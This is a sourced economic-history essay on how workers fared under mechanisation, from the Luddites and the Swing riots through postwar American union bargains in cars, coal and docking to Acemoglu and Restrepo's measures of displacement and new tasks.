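The croppers stated in an 1817 petition that Yorkshire's gig mills had increased from 5 to 72 since 1806, and its mechanical shears from 100 to 1,462. By their count, 1,170 of 3,378 croppers had no work and 1,445 had only part-time work. The petition is not a neutral source, and trade was bad after the war, but hand cropping did disappear within a generation. Thompson quotes a description of former croppers in Leeds carrying water, sweeping up refuse and selling oranges and gingerbread in the street.

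Framework knitters made stockings on a hand-operated frame invented by the clergyman William Lee in 1589. Most rented their frames and worked at home for merchants called hosiers. Around 1800 a knitter might earn 14 or 15 shillings a week. Fancy stockings then went out of fashion, war disrupted exports, and some hosiers cut costs by selling "cut-ups". These were cut from a wide piece of fabric and sewn together, rather than knitted to the shape of the leg like a proper stocking. They were cheap and soon fell apart, and knitters believed they ruined the reputation of the whole trade. Knitters also objected to lower piece rates, high frame rents and "colts", who were workers without a full apprenticeship.

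Knitters became poorer before their trade was automated. Britain had about 30,000 knitting frames in 1812 and more than 48,000 in 1844, yet by the 1840s many knitters took home only 6 or 7 shillings a week. Steam-powered knitting became common only after that. As in weaving before 1813, pay was low because the trade was crowded and demand was weak.

### The Luddite years, 1811 to 1816

The movement began among the knitters. On 11 March 1811, after a protest about pay in Nottingham, a crowd broke about 60 frames in the nearby village of Arnold. Attacks resumed in November, and letters began to arrive in the name of Ned Ludd, an imaginary leader. By February 1812, bands of men had destroyed around 1,000 frames in Nottinghamshire, Leicestershire and Derbyshire. They broke frames that made cut-ups or belonged to hosiers who paid below the agreed rates, and often left others nearby alone. Some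 hosiers raised their rates that winter.

The government sent troops and proposed the death penalty for breaking frames, which until then had carried a maximum of fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony. Lord Byron opposed the bill in his first speech in the House of Lords, but it became law in March 1812. Meanwhile the knitters, led by Gravener Henson, turned to Parliament again and petitioned for a law against cut-ups and other abuses. The House of Commons passed a weakened version in July, but the House of Lords rejected it.

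In Yorkshire, croppers began attacking shearing frames in early 1812. They destroyed those in small workshops first and then turned to the large mills. On the night of 11 April, about 150 men attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, where Cartwright, a few workers and some soldiers fired on them from inside. Two attackers died. Later that month, croppers shot dead William Horsfall, a mill owner and outspoken supporter of the machines.

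In Lancashire and Cheshire, where food was very expensive, riots over bread overlapped with attacks on power looms. Defenders and soldiers killed several people at a mill in Middleton on 20 and 21 April, and a crowd burned down another in Westhoughton on 24 April. At the height of the disturbances, the government had about 12,000 troops in the affected counties, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808.

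Courts in Lancaster and Chester sentenced rioters to death in the spring of 1812. In January 1813, the authorities in York hanged 17 men, three of them for Horsfall's murder, and the Yorkshire movement ended. Knitters in the Midlands broke frames again in 1814. The last major attack came in June 1816, when men destroyed more than 50 lace machines at John Heathcoat's factory in Loughborough. Heathcoat, who had invented the machine that undercut the Bedford lacemakers, then moved his business to Devon.

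### What the Luddites wanted

Acemoglu and Restrepo give the usual account, that machines displaced artisans in spinning and weaving and that this triggered the Luddite riots. This fits Lancashire and, if cloth finishing is included, Yorkshire, but not Nottinghamshire, where the movement began.

The historian Eric Hobsbawm, in *The Machine Breakers* (1952), called such attacks "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters who worked alone at home could not easily strike, because a hosier could always find somebody else to take the work. Breaking frames stopped production whether or not everyone supported the dispute. On this reading, the attacks were a way to put pressure on employers, and most machine breakers had no objection to machinery as such. Hobsbawm was answering historians such as J. H. Plumb, who had dismissed Luddism as pointless and frenzied.

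Hobsbawm's account explains why knitters spared some frames, but it works less well for the croppers, who wanted the shearing frames gone. Thompson's explanation covers both trades. He argued that workers had relied on old laws and customs that regulated apprenticeship, quality and pay, and turned to violence when Parliament abolished these protections while still prohibiting unions. Workers sometimes sought alternatives to a ban. One proposal in Yorkshire was to introduce the machines gradually and tax the cloth they finished at sixpence a yard, with the money going to croppers looking for work. A pamphlet of 1780 had already suggested a similar tax on spinning machines, which Schneider thinks may be the first proposal for an automation tax.

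Thompson also believed that some Luddites were planning a revolution, but this claim is weaker because it depends heavily on reports by government spies, who had an interest in finding plots. Later historians such as Malcolm Thomis rejected it.

A third group of historians sees the Luddites as defending their own position at everyone else's expense. Joel Mokyr has argued that new technology often fails because those who would lose from it are powerful enough to block it, and that Britain industrialised partly because its government refused to let them. His argument is compatible with much of what Hobsbawm and Thompson wrote, since the croppers could be right about their own losses while the country gained from cheaper cloth. A tax of the kind the croppers proposed would have been one way to share that gain.

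### Threshing machines and the 1830 riots

The Luddite attacks were too few and too concentrated for a statistical test, but the next wave of machine breaking was large and widespread enough for one. In August 1830, farm workers in Kent began destroying threshing machines, which separate grain from straw and husks. Over the next two years, more than 3,000 riots broke out across 45 counties in the name of another imaginary leader, Captain Swing. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive.

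In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) searched newspaper advertisements and farming surveys for threshing machines and matched them with riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 13.6 percent of parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1 percent of those with one. The average parish had 0.31 riots, and each recorded machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more after adjusting for population density, occupations, distance from the first riot and other differences.

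This comparison could understate the machines' effect if farmers avoided buying them where they expected trouble, or overstate it if something else encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil. Heavy clay was hard to cultivate, so farmers on it grew less wheat, the only crop for which early machines were profitable, and bought fewer machines. Parishes with heavy soil also had fewer riots in 1830, but not in earlier decades. If soil affected riots only through machines, each additional recorded machine caused 6.4 to 6.6 riots.

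That number is too large to take literally. Among 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines, only 36 had advertised one, so the records miss most machines. If they capture one in nine everywhere, the effect of each actual machine is about 0.7 riots. The method also cannot rule out that the poor harvest of 1830 hit wheat-growing parishes harder, which would have caused riots there even without machines. The evidence that threshing machines contributed to the unrest is strong, but the exact size of their effect is uncertain.

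The riots also depended on whether workers had other ways to make a living. The association between machines and riots was about a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns as in the other half. The association was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which labourers had once kept a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these comparisons suggestive, because the soil method does not work in the smaller samples. The comparisons fit the history of the hand spinners, who lost most where there was no other work.

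Resistance may also have delayed mechanisation. An earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting grew more slowly for decades in areas with riots, but the main text of the published article leaves this out.

### Power and the direction of technology

Acemoglu and Johnson draw a broader conclusion from these years, which they also develop in their book *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that workers share in the gains from new technology only if it creates new tasks for people as well as automating old ones, and only if workers have enough power to claim part of the proceeds. Britain before about 1830 met neither condition.

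Workers clearly had little power. Fewer than one in ten men could vote before 1832. The law banned unions until 1824, but mill owners in the same district could agree not to hire workers who had left another mill. Parliament rejected a minimum wage for weavers in 1808. When petitions failed, many weavers joined the campaign for the vote, and in August 1819 troops attacked a peaceful crowd of perhaps 60,000 in Manchester, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

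It is less clear how far greater bargaining power would have helped these workers. The croppers had a strong union and, for a while, a law on their side, which delayed the machines and protected their pay until the government changed the law and sent in the army. A minimum wage would have helped the weavers who kept their work, but it could not have created enough demand for the cloth of everyone who had entered the trade, and it would have made power looms profitable sooner. Hand spinners could perhaps have won higher rates from the merchants, but bargaining could not have kept work in the villages when a mill could make the same yarn in a small fraction of the time.

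The other part of the argument is that inventors and employers could have chosen differently. Spinning is the best example. Small jennies fitted into a cottage, whereas Arkwright's water frame needed a mill. Lancashire spinners told Parliament in 1780 that the jennies were "in the Hands of the Poor" and the patent machines mostly in the hands of the rich. If the jenny had become the standard machine, more families might have owned their equipment and kept the profit. But the choice of technology mattered more for ownership than for the number of people displaced, because every jenny still replaced several spinning wheels and most hand spinners would have lost their work either way.

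Acemoglu and Johnson argue that both conditions improved after about 1850. Railways and engineering created new work in design, repair and administration, and workers gained the vote and legal recognition for their unions. Real wages grew strongly in the same period, though more investment and cheaper food may also have contributed.

### Who was repaid

Cheaper cloth helped almost everyone who bought it, but the savings were small compared with what spinners and weavers lost. Defenders of the early machines often argue that cheaper cloth and factory jobs made up for the losses within a generation. Suppose a farm labourer's family had 120 pence a week, including 20 from spinning, and spent 12 on cloth. If the price of cloth halved and the spinning income disappeared, the family would save 6 pence but lose 20, leaving it 14 pence a week worse off. A neighbour who had never spun would be 6 pence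 better off. For a weaver who also spent 12 pence on cloth and whose pay had fallen from 240 to 99 pence, even free cloth would have made up less than a tenth of the loss.

Factory jobs did not make up for the displaced workers' losses either. The jobs went largely to women and children in the mill towns, and the real pay of cotton factory workers hardly rose between about 1820 and 1850. A weaver who was 20 in 1800 would have been 70 by 1850. Death rates in the growing industrial towns also rose from the 1820s, and in parts of Manchester 7,095 people shared 33 toilets.

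Other trades did not make up the difference quickly either. Coal miners in Northumberland earned about the same money wage in 1822 as in 1800. Estimates of economy-wide real wage growth between 1770 and 1833 range from 8 to 40 percent, and Allen's series shows no growth between 1800 and 1830. Even Mokyr, who is generally optimistic about technology, wrote with colleagues in 2015 that by many estimates wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect the higher productivity.

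Some people did gain early. Mill owners made large profits, foreign customers got cheaper cloth, and weavers, many of them men, prospered for about twenty years from the machines that had put women out of work. Their children and grandchildren earned far more than any hand worker had. The women who had spun at home came to depend on husbands and fathers whose wages often could not support a family. Schneider thinks the loss of spinning is probably an important reason why British women's paid employment did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s.

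## American industry from the 1940s to the 1970s: case histories of shared gains

American workers won something close to the tax on machine-finished cloth that the Yorkshire croppers had failed to get a century and a half earlier. In 1950, coal companies agreed to pay 30 cents into a union welfare fund for every ton they mined, and the miners' union stopped resisting machines. Ten years later, employers on the Pacific docks promised $29 million for a similar purpose. Carmakers had by then begun to grant annual raises in advance. Pay across the country roughly kept pace with productivity in these decades. The three bargains helped some workers share in the gains, but most coal jobs disappeared.

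### Pay and productivity from 1947 to 1973

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming roughly doubled between 1947 and 1973, and so did median family income, according to Levy and Temin (2007) in *Inequality and Institutions in 20th Century America*. Both therefore grew by about 2.7 percent a year. Average hourly pay, as measured by the BLS, grew only about a quarter of a percentage point a year more slowly than productivity.

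Family income also rises when a second person in the household takes a job, so Levy and Temin estimated the pay of individual full-time workers too. The figures below are in 2005 dollars and include benefits. The last row shows the median income among the top 1 percent of tax returns.

| Group | 1950 | 1973 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 35–44 who finished only high school | $24,145 | $46,994 | 2.9% |
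| Men aged 35–44 with a bachelor's degree | $34,235 | $70,512 | 3.2% |
| Middle of the top 1 percent | $163,259 | $221,229 | 1.3% |

By the early 1970s, a machine operator earned more in real terms than most managers had in 1950, and the very rich were the group whose incomes had grown more slowly than productivity.

Levy and Temin also divide the median full-time worker's compensation by output per worker. This ratio stayed fairly steady from 1950 to the late 1970s, then fell from 0.60 in 1980 to 0.43 in 2005. They call it a bargaining power index, but it could also have fallen because the typical worker's own productivity rose more slowly than the average. They have no comparable pay data for 1951 to 1959, so they use family incomes for those years.

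### Cars: raises by formula

Strikes were common in the years after the war. General Motors (GM) had begun a $3.5 billion expansion and needed to avoid long stoppages, but its head, Charles Wilson, expected inflation to keep provoking strikes. In 1948 the company offered the United Auto Workers (UAW) a two-year contract with two new clauses. A cost-of-living clause tied wages to the consumer price index, and an "annual improvement factor" raised them by a further 2 percent a year as the workers' share of rising productivity.

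Suppose a worker earned $1.50 an hour and prices rose by 5 percent. The cost-of-living clause would add about 7.5 cents, which only preserved what the wage could buy. The second clause would add 3 cents, a real gain. The cost-of-living clause could also lower pay. *The 'Escalator Clause' Today* (Winters, 1950) reported that GM workers had just taken their second cut of 2 cents an hour. Prices then rose again, and TIME's *Wages & Salaries* put the total gain from the clause after four years at 26 cents an hour. The union wanted to make 21 of those cents permanent in case prices fell.

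The improvement factor depended only loosely on productivity, because negotiators fixed it in advance and did not adjust it to actual results in GM's plants. Workers would get their raise even if productivity stalled. If output per hour at a carmaker instead rose 4 percent a year for five years while real wages rose 2 percent a year, the real labour cost of a car would fall by 9 percent, and shareholders or customers would get the difference.

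Walter Reuther, who led the UAW, thought 2 percent was too low, and the national figures support him. Over the 26 years to 1973, 2 percent a year compounds to a gain of 67 percent, well short of the doubling in output per hour. The union kept pushing the factor up. It was 4 cents an hour in 1952, and MotorCities records a rise to 5 cents in May 1953, along with 10 cents more for production workers and better pensions. The Detroit Free Press reported that the next contract made it 6 cents or 2.5 percent, whichever was higher. At 2.5 percent, the gain over 26 years would be 90 percent.

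In return, the union left decisions about production and investment to the company. GM could install whatever machines it liked, and workers gave up the right to protest against reassignments. Reuther said he accepted the formula only because neither government nor industry was acting in the public interest. The two sides renewed it in 1950 for five years, adding a pension and half the cost of health insurance. *Fortune* magazine called the deal the Treaty of Detroit and wrote that GM "may have paid a billion for peace but it got a bargain". In 1949, the company had made the largest profit of any American corporation yet.

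The terms spread well beyond GM. Ford had agreed to a pension first, Chrysler gave in after an expensive strike, and the rubber and steel companies followed. Levy and Temin cite a 1962 study by Otto Eckstein and Thomas Wilson, who found that wages in a group of heavy industries moved almost identically in the 1950s and raised pay in some other industries. Even firms without unions often came close to matching union conditions. Workers on the shop floor were less satisfied, because the grievance procedure was slow and complaints about daily conditions piled up.

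### Coal: fewer miners at higher wages

John L. Lewis, president of the United Mine Workers, faced a shrinking market as customers switched from coal to oil. In the late 1940s, he decided the union should encourage mechanisation. According to David (2024), in *Mechanization Agreement*, the union knew this would eliminate jobs and close the less efficient mines, but believed that higher wages and better conditions justified these losses.

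The agreement of March 1950 ended a strike by about 370,000 miners that had begun on 6 February and continued in defiance of a court order. *Contract for U.S. Miners* (1950), in the Press, a New Zealand newspaper, gives the terms as 70 cents more a day and an increase in payments to the welfare and retirement funds from 20 to 30 cents a ton. A further rise of $1.60 soon brought the basic wage to $16.35 a day, according to the trade magazine Coal Age. Together, the two rises added $2.30 a day, or 16 percent, to the wage before the agreement.

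If a coal company replaces half its miners with machines and digs the same amount of coal, a levy on tonnage still raises the same amount of money, while a levy on wages raises half as much. Unlike a higher wage, the tonnage levy also gives the company no extra reason to replace people. By the mid-1960s the rate was 40 cents a ton. At that rate, a levy on every ton mined in 1970 would have raised about $239 million for the fund, or nearly $2,000 for each production worker still in the industry.

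Companies could avoid the levy by buying coal from mines that did not pay it. The union therefore negotiated a charge of 80 cents on every ton a company acquired on which nobody had paid the 40-cent levy. A federal appeals court considered whether the charge was legal, and Bazelon set out its terms in *International Union, United Mine Workers of America*.

Machines spread quickly in coal mining. The continuous mining machine, which cuts and loads coal in one operation, appeared in 1948, and by the early 1970s it dug more than half of all underground coal. Surface mining, where each worker produced more than twice as much as underground, grew from under 5 percent of output in 1930 to 44 percent in 1970. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1973) counts 657,000 production workers in soft-coal mines in 1923 and 120,000 in 1970. Its figures imply about 129,000 in 1961, roughly a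 third of the number on strike in 1950. Yet output in 1970 was 5 percent below the record set in 1947.

Even if daily pay had doubled between 1950 and 1961, job losses on that scale would have cut the total wage bill by about 30 percent. This fall does not show up in the average wage of working miners.

Competition from other fuels also contributed to the job losses, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, by reducing demand for coal until 1962. Lewis could reasonably argue that expensive hand-loaded coal would have lost even more customers. From 1962, power stations bought more coal each year, and employment fell by only 7 percent between 1961 and 1970. Nobody can say how many jobs slower mechanisation would have saved, but the agreement spread its benefits very unevenly between the miners who stayed and those who left.

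### The Pacific docks: buying out the work rules

Pacific dockers could offer to give up work rules that kept new methods off the waterfront. Eight men were assigned to each hatch of a ship, and four rested while the other four worked. The rules limited many sling loads to 2,100 pounds. When cargo arrived on a pallet, dockers had to unload it onto the pier and stack it on another pallet before it could go aboard.

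The employers and the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), led by Harry Bridges, made a trial agreement in 1959 that provided $1.5 million for the workers. They reached the full agreement in October 1960. Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), employers would add $5 million a year for five and a half years. In return, they could use labour-saving machines, end the double handling of cargo and send only four men into the hold when machines did the lifting, rather than the six or eight required for work by hand. The union could still object to dangerous or exhausting work.

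The fund paid for early retirement, lump sums at normal retirement, and death and disability benefits. It also guaranteed a minimum weekly income, which the union had set at 35 hours' pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977) adds that the settlement prohibited layoffs due to higher productivity. But the income guarantee applied only if new methods had reduced the work, not if trade was bad. Benefits would shrink if the fund ran short, so employers knew exactly what they would pay. Their payments came to about $310 a year for each of the roughly 16,000 registered men.

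Only those registered men qualified. The "B men", who were on probation, and unregistered casual workers ranked below them. FoundSF's *B Men and Automation*, a hostile account of the union's leadership, says that they did most of the work in the hold, where employers had increased the pace most. The full members benefited from a boom in trade, partly due to the Vietnam War. By 1966 the fund had $13 million left, and FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* reports that the union paid it out as $1,200 bonuses to 10,000 full-time dockers. Even so, 42 percent of the full members voted against the next contract, which dropped the income guarantee.

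Employers were slow to bring in the promised machines. The union complained that they were getting more output by working people harder, and in 1963 Bridges demanded that they mechanise faster. In 1965 an arbitrator ordered them to provide more forklifts and winches. These details come from a 2023 article in Air Freight News, which draws largely on a 1979 book by Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director. Containers then transformed the work. Containerised cargo at Pacific ports rose from under 0.5 million tons in 1960 to 8.7 million in 1970.

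| | 1960 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity, Pacific docks | 100 | 239 |
| Registered dockers, Pacific coast | 16,002 | 14,381 |
| Dockers, Atlantic and Gulf coasts | 27,998 | 18,197 |
| Extra pay for a day shift on the Pacific coast | $1.62 | $1.72 |

Employment fell by 10 percent on the Pacific coast and 35 percent on the other coasts, where dockers resisted the new methods more. The comparison overstates the agreement's effect on jobs, because trade with Asia was growing fast and would have supported jobs in Pacific ports anyway. The agreement seems to have improved dockers' security more than their pay, since the Pacific dockers' pay lead over the others hardly changed (last row of the table).

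Their annual earnings rose by 90 percent between 1970 and 1977, but consumer prices rose by more than half, so real earnings rose by roughly a fifth. Productivity more than doubled over the same period. Some of the rest of the gain paid for cranes and new ships, and the remainder went to shipping companies and their customers.

Containers also moved work off the docks, because anyone could fill them at an inland warehouse. A dispute over who should fill them led to a strike that closed the Pacific ports for 134 days in 1971 and 1972. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* supplement for 1969–75, the settlement guaranteed full members 36 hours' pay a week and B men 18. A tax of $1 a ton on containers packed by outsiders was meant to help pay for the guarantee, but a federal judge struck it down within months. The union's Pacific workforce, including clerks and foremen,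 fell from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975, mainly because employers did not replace people who left.

### The automation alarm

Many Americans in these years expected machines to cause mass unemployment. Unemployment was above 5 percent every year from 1958 to 1964, and President Kennedy called maintaining full employment despite automation the major domestic challenge of the 1960s. In 1964 a group of writers and academics, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, warned President Johnson that computers and self-regulating machines were breaking the link between work and income. It asked for a guaranteed income for everyone.

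Congress responded that year by creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, whose members included Reuther, Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM and the economist Robert Solow. In its February 1966 report, the commission concluded that technical change had sped up without a sharp break, and it expected none in the following ten years. It blamed high unemployment mainly on weak demand for goods and services, and wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Because individual workers could still lose their livelihoods, it proposed public jobs for people who could not find others, a minimum income for families, two years of free education after high school and a computerised system for matching workers with vacancies.

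Unemployment had already begun to fall and reached 3.5 percent in 1969, as the commission's diagnosis implied it could. But much of the extra demand came from government borrowing for the Vietnam War, which also pushed inflation above 5 percent. The forecast about technology was right for the decade, but productivity growth collapsed after 1973, which the commission had not expected. Unemployment rose to 8.5 percent in 1975, with little sign that faster automation was responsible.

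Congress funded public jobs in the 1970s but never enacted the general minimum income. The commission's larger oversight was to treat unemployment as the main danger. It gave much less attention to the possibility that people would have jobs but their pay would fall behind productivity, as the median worker's did in the following decades.

### Why pay kept up

Levy and Temin argue that institutions spread the gains. Besides unions, they point to the minimum wage, top income tax rates far above today's and a government that openly told companies what was acceptable. In 1962, Kennedy's economists published guideposts under which pay should rise as fast as productivity, which would keep labour's share of income constant. Walter Heller, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, had to explain that this did not give workers all the gains, because income from capital could grow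 just as fast. When the steel companies raised prices after the union had accepted a moderate settlement, Kennedy attacked them in public and threatened to withhold government orders, and they backed down.

The evidence on norms is mostly circumstantial, but Levy and Temin compare two changes in tax policy. Executives' pay did not surge after Congress cut the top tax rate sharply in 1964, yet the incomes of the richest 1 percent continued to rise rapidly after it raised the top rate in the early 1990s. Tax rates alone therefore cannot explain executives' pay. Pressure from the White House might explain the difference, although the market for executives could also have changed in the meantime.

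The evidence on unions is stronger. *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (Farber, Herbst and colleagues, 2021) draws on more than 500 older opinion polls, mostly by Gallup, because official surveys did not ask about union membership until 1973, when unions were already declining. In these polls, union households had incomes 10 to 20 percent higher than similar non-union households. The paper also calculates what the distribution of income would have been if union households had earned only as much as similar non-union households. By this calculation, the growth of unions explains over a quarter of the fall in inequality between 1936 and 1968.

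That method leaves out any effect on workers outside unions, such as the spread of the carmakers' terms to them, so it may understate unions' total effect. To check whether unions were the cause, Farber and colleagues used the 1935 law protecting unions and the wartime board that promoted them in defence plants, both of which made organising easier. States whose industries were more affected had larger increases in union membership and larger falls in inequality. Defence production for the Korean War, which came with no such support for unions, had neither effect.

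Levy and Temin note that negotiators largely ignored Black workers and other minorities. But the polls show that in the peak decades, union households were more likely than others to be non-white and had much less education. Non-white and less-educated households also gained more than average from membership. Both findings can be true if Black workers gained when a union contract covered them, but had little influence over its terms and were shut out of many of the best jobs.

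Growth may explain more of the rise in pay than institutions do. A union premium of 10 to 20 percent is small beside a near-doubling of pay, and union membership was slowly declining for most of the period. Levy and Temin's own figures also fit poorly with their emphasis on institutions. They describe male college graduates as the group least affected by institutions, yet those men's pay grew faster than that of high school graduates, whom unions and the minimum wage helped most. Growth also helped to sustain the institutions. Levy and Temin write that the arrangements survived because the economy was producing rising incomes for most groups.

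Fast growth made the earlier raises affordable, but later decades show that growth alone does not determine who receives the gains. Between 1980 and 2005, productivity rose by 67 percent, while the median full-time worker's compensation rose by only 19 percent. Productivity growth, at 2.1 percent a year, was slower than before 1973 but had not stagnated. This does not prove that unions made the difference, because technology and trade changed too. Taken together, the evidence suggests that unions and norms mattered most for how pay was distributed between the middle and the top, and much less for how fast average pay grew.

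Tight labour markets helped raise pay in the late 1960s, when employers had to compete for workers. They are a weaker explanation for pay growth from 1958 to 1964, when unemployment was fairly high. Steady wage growth also softened the effects of displacement. If pay grew at 2.9 percent a year, a worker who lost a job and took a 20 percent pay cut would return to the old wage in about eight years. At the 0.7 percent typical of 1980 to 2005, it would take about 32 years.

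Schooling mainly affects differences in pay between workers. Only 5 percent of the labour force had a bachelor's degree in 1940, and the number of graduates then grew quickly enough to limit their pay advantage. That helps to explain why high school graduates did not fall far behind, but it is less useful for explaining why pay as a whole kept up with output. New kinds of work are a more likely explanation, since by Acemoglu and Restrepo's accounting they roughly offset displacement by automation until the late 1980s.

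### Bargains that left a record

The three agreements are famous because both sides wanted to keep them. In all three, employers bargained together or followed one another's terms, so a company that paid more did not have to fear that its main rivals would pay less. The unions could stop production across much of an industry, and car sales and Pacific trade were growing. Where these conditions were missing, there was usually no such agreement to study.

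Farm workers are the largest omission from these case histories. Mechanical cotton pickers displaced large numbers of them in the South after the war, many of them Black. The 1935 law that protected union organising did not cover farm labour, and the displaced workers received no payment for each bale the machines picked.

The surviving records also cover the people who kept their jobs. Official wage histories list what miners and dockers earned under each contract, but not what happened to miners who left. A fairer sample would start with every trade that was mechanising in 1950 and include all of its workers over time. Coal would then count for far more than the docks, because the 1960 agreement protected about 16,000 dockers, while some 240,000 mining jobs had disappeared in the eleven years after the coal strike.

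## Measuring displacement and new work in industry accounts

The claim that new work roughly offset automation in postwar America comes from national accounts, which record each industry's output and pay but not its tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore inferred changes in tasks from changes in each industry's labour share. They concluded that automation sped up after 1987 while the creation of new tasks slowed. Autor and colleagues looked for new work directly, by counting job titles that the Census Bureau had not listed before. Their counts confirm that new work is common but do not show whether it has become rarer.

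### From labour shares to tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo start with the private sector's wage bill per head of population. It grows if pay rises or if a larger fraction of the population has a job. They split this growth into four parts:

- The productivity effect, which they measure as growth in output per head of population.
- The composition effect, which comes from activity moving between industries with different labour shares.
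- The substitution effect, which is the change in labour shares that wages and the cost of capital would cause if every task stayed with people or machines as before.
- The change in task content, which is whatever remains.

The first two parts come straight from the accounts. The substitution effect in each industry is

(1 − σ) × (1 − labour share) × (wage growth − growth in the hire price of capital − growth in workers' efficiency relative to machines)

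where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Acemoglu and Restrepo set it to 0.8, following an estimate by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval. They assume that workers' relative efficiency grew by 2 percent a year before 1987 and 1.46 percent a year afterwards.

Suppose an industry's labour share falls from 60 to 54 percent over five years. Wages rise by 18 percent, the hire price of capital rises by 3 percent and workers become 7.5 percent more efficient relative to machines. Adjusted for efficiency, labour has become 7.5 percent more expensive relative to capital, which should have raised the labour share by 0.2 × 0.4 × 7.5, or 0.6 percent. Instead it fell by 10.5 percent in logarithms. The task content has therefore moved against labour by 11.1 percent, or 2.2 percent a year. If the industry pays 2 percent of the country's wages, it contributes about 0.04 percentage points a year to the national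 total.

The correction for prices is small both in this example and in the American data. The change in task content is therefore almost the same as the change in an industry's own labour share, so anything else that moves the labour share will look like automation or new tasks.

To separate displacement from reinstatement, Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that in any five-year period an industry either automates or creates new tasks, but not both. They average each industry's changes over five years, count a fall as displacement and a rise as reinstatement, and add up the results across industries.

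### Before and after 1987

The figures below are in percent a year and cover 43 industries in the first period and 61 in the second. The last row is the remainder, calculated from the other rows.

| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the wage bill per head | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| Productivity effect | 2.4 | 1.54 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |
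| Composition and substitution effects | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |

In the first period, displacement alone would have cut demand for labour by about 17 percent over forty years, but reinstatement offset nearly all of it. In the second, the net loss of 0.35 percent a year added up to about 10 percent. Faster displacement accounted for roughly two thirds of the deterioration, and weaker reinstatement for the rest.

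Slower economic growth hurt the wage bill more than either did. Annual growth of the wage bill fell by 1.17 percentage points between the two periods, and slower growth in output per head accounts for 0.86 points of that, or almost three quarters. Acemoglu and Restrepo think the two problems are connected. New tasks raise productivity, so an economy that creates fewer of them grows more slowly, and so-so automation adds little growth to compensate.

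They suspect that incentives shifted the balance. American tax law subsidises equipment and taxes employment, large technology companies favour products that need few people, and the government has reduced its support for long-term research. These conjectures are reasonable, but the industry accounts cannot test them.

Displacement was fastest in manufacturing, at about 1.1 percent a year, or roughly 30 percent over the second period. The quantity of manufactured goods still grew by about 3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007. But their relative prices fell, which reduced the manufacturing wage bill by about 40 percent between 1987 and 2017, slightly more than displacement did. Part of what factory workers lost therefore went to people who bought manufactured goods.

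### The farm comparison

American farm workers faced much sharper displacement in the nineteenth century. Farming's labour share fell from 33 to 17 percent between about 1850 and 1870, but workers gained from the move into industry, where new jobs probably helped to raise the labour share from 47 to 55 percent by 1890. Tractors and combine harvesters displaced more farm workers in the next century.

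Workers after 1987 lacked two advantages that earlier workers had. Acemoglu and Restrepo find no comparable burst of new tasks. Activity was still moving between industries, now from manufacturing to services, but labour's share was similar in both sectors, so the shift did little for labour as a whole.

The historical figures come from a 1960 study by Edward Budd and count only wages. They leave out the income of farmers who work their own land, though much of it is payment for labour. Estimates by D. Gale Johnson that include such income put the labour share in the early 1900s at 45 to 55 percent in farming and 70 percent in the whole economy, compared with 18 and 47 percent from wages alone. The proportional gap between farming and the rest of the economy is about half as large on Johnson's figures, so the move off the farm raised the national labour share by less than Budd's data suggest.

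Acemoglu and Restrepo reply that owners' income stayed a roughly constant fraction of each sector's income, so the labour share still fell in farming and rose elsewhere. That seems right for the period as a whole. But the steep fall between 1850 and 1870 spans the Civil War and the end of slavery, which changed how Southern farms paid for labour and could have changed the wage share even without mechanisation.

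### What else moves an industry's labour share

Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that their method can give wrong results if markups change or if employers gain power over pay. A rise in the average markup from 1.10 to about 1.22 would produce the entire 10 percent loss after 1987 without any automation. Rising markups would also explain why productivity growth was so weak, since they lower the labour share without making anyone more productive. So-so automation can also explain a falling labour share alongside weak productivity growth, and the national totals give no reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

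Trade causes a smaller problem. Imports of finished goods change an industry's size rather than its labour share, and Acemoglu and Restrepo find no connection between Chinese imports and their measure of task content. But if a company closes its sewing department and buys the same work from abroad, its labour share falls as if it had bought sewing machines that needed no operators. Industries that offshored more did show larger losses, but they were mostly not the ones that automated heavily, so allowing for offshoring barely changes the estimated relationship with automation.

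Errors in the data affect the gross figures for displacement and reinstatement more than the difference between them. If statisticians overstate an industry's labour share for a few years and then correct it, the method shows reinstatement followed by an equal amount of displacement, even though neither occurred. Averaging over five years removes some of this noise. Both estimates are larger when Acemoglu and Restrepo use yearly changes instead, so the nearly equal figures of 0.48 and 0.47 percent before 1987 may partly reflect errors that cancel out.

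The assumption that industries never automate and create tasks at the same time has the opposite effect. If automation cuts an industry's demand for labour by 3 percent while new tasks add 2 percent, the method records 1 percent of displacement and no reinstatement. Industries must often do both at once. *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* (2019), from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives the example of the internet, which probably reduced demand for corporate librarians while creating work for web designers and search engine optimisers. The net change of −0.35 percent a year is therefore more reliable than the separate figures for displacement and reinstatement.

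Acemoglu and Restrepo also compared their results for 1987 to 2017 with outside evidence on each industry. They used three measures of automation (robots, routine jobs and firms' use of automated equipment) and four measures of new tasks, such as the number of workers in occupations with many new job titles. All seven were related to task content in the expected direction. For example, industries with ten percentage points more routine jobs in 1990 lost about 4 percent more task content over the following decades. That relationship becomes weaker and statistically unclear after allowing for the difference between manufacturing and other industries, but the one for robots remains.

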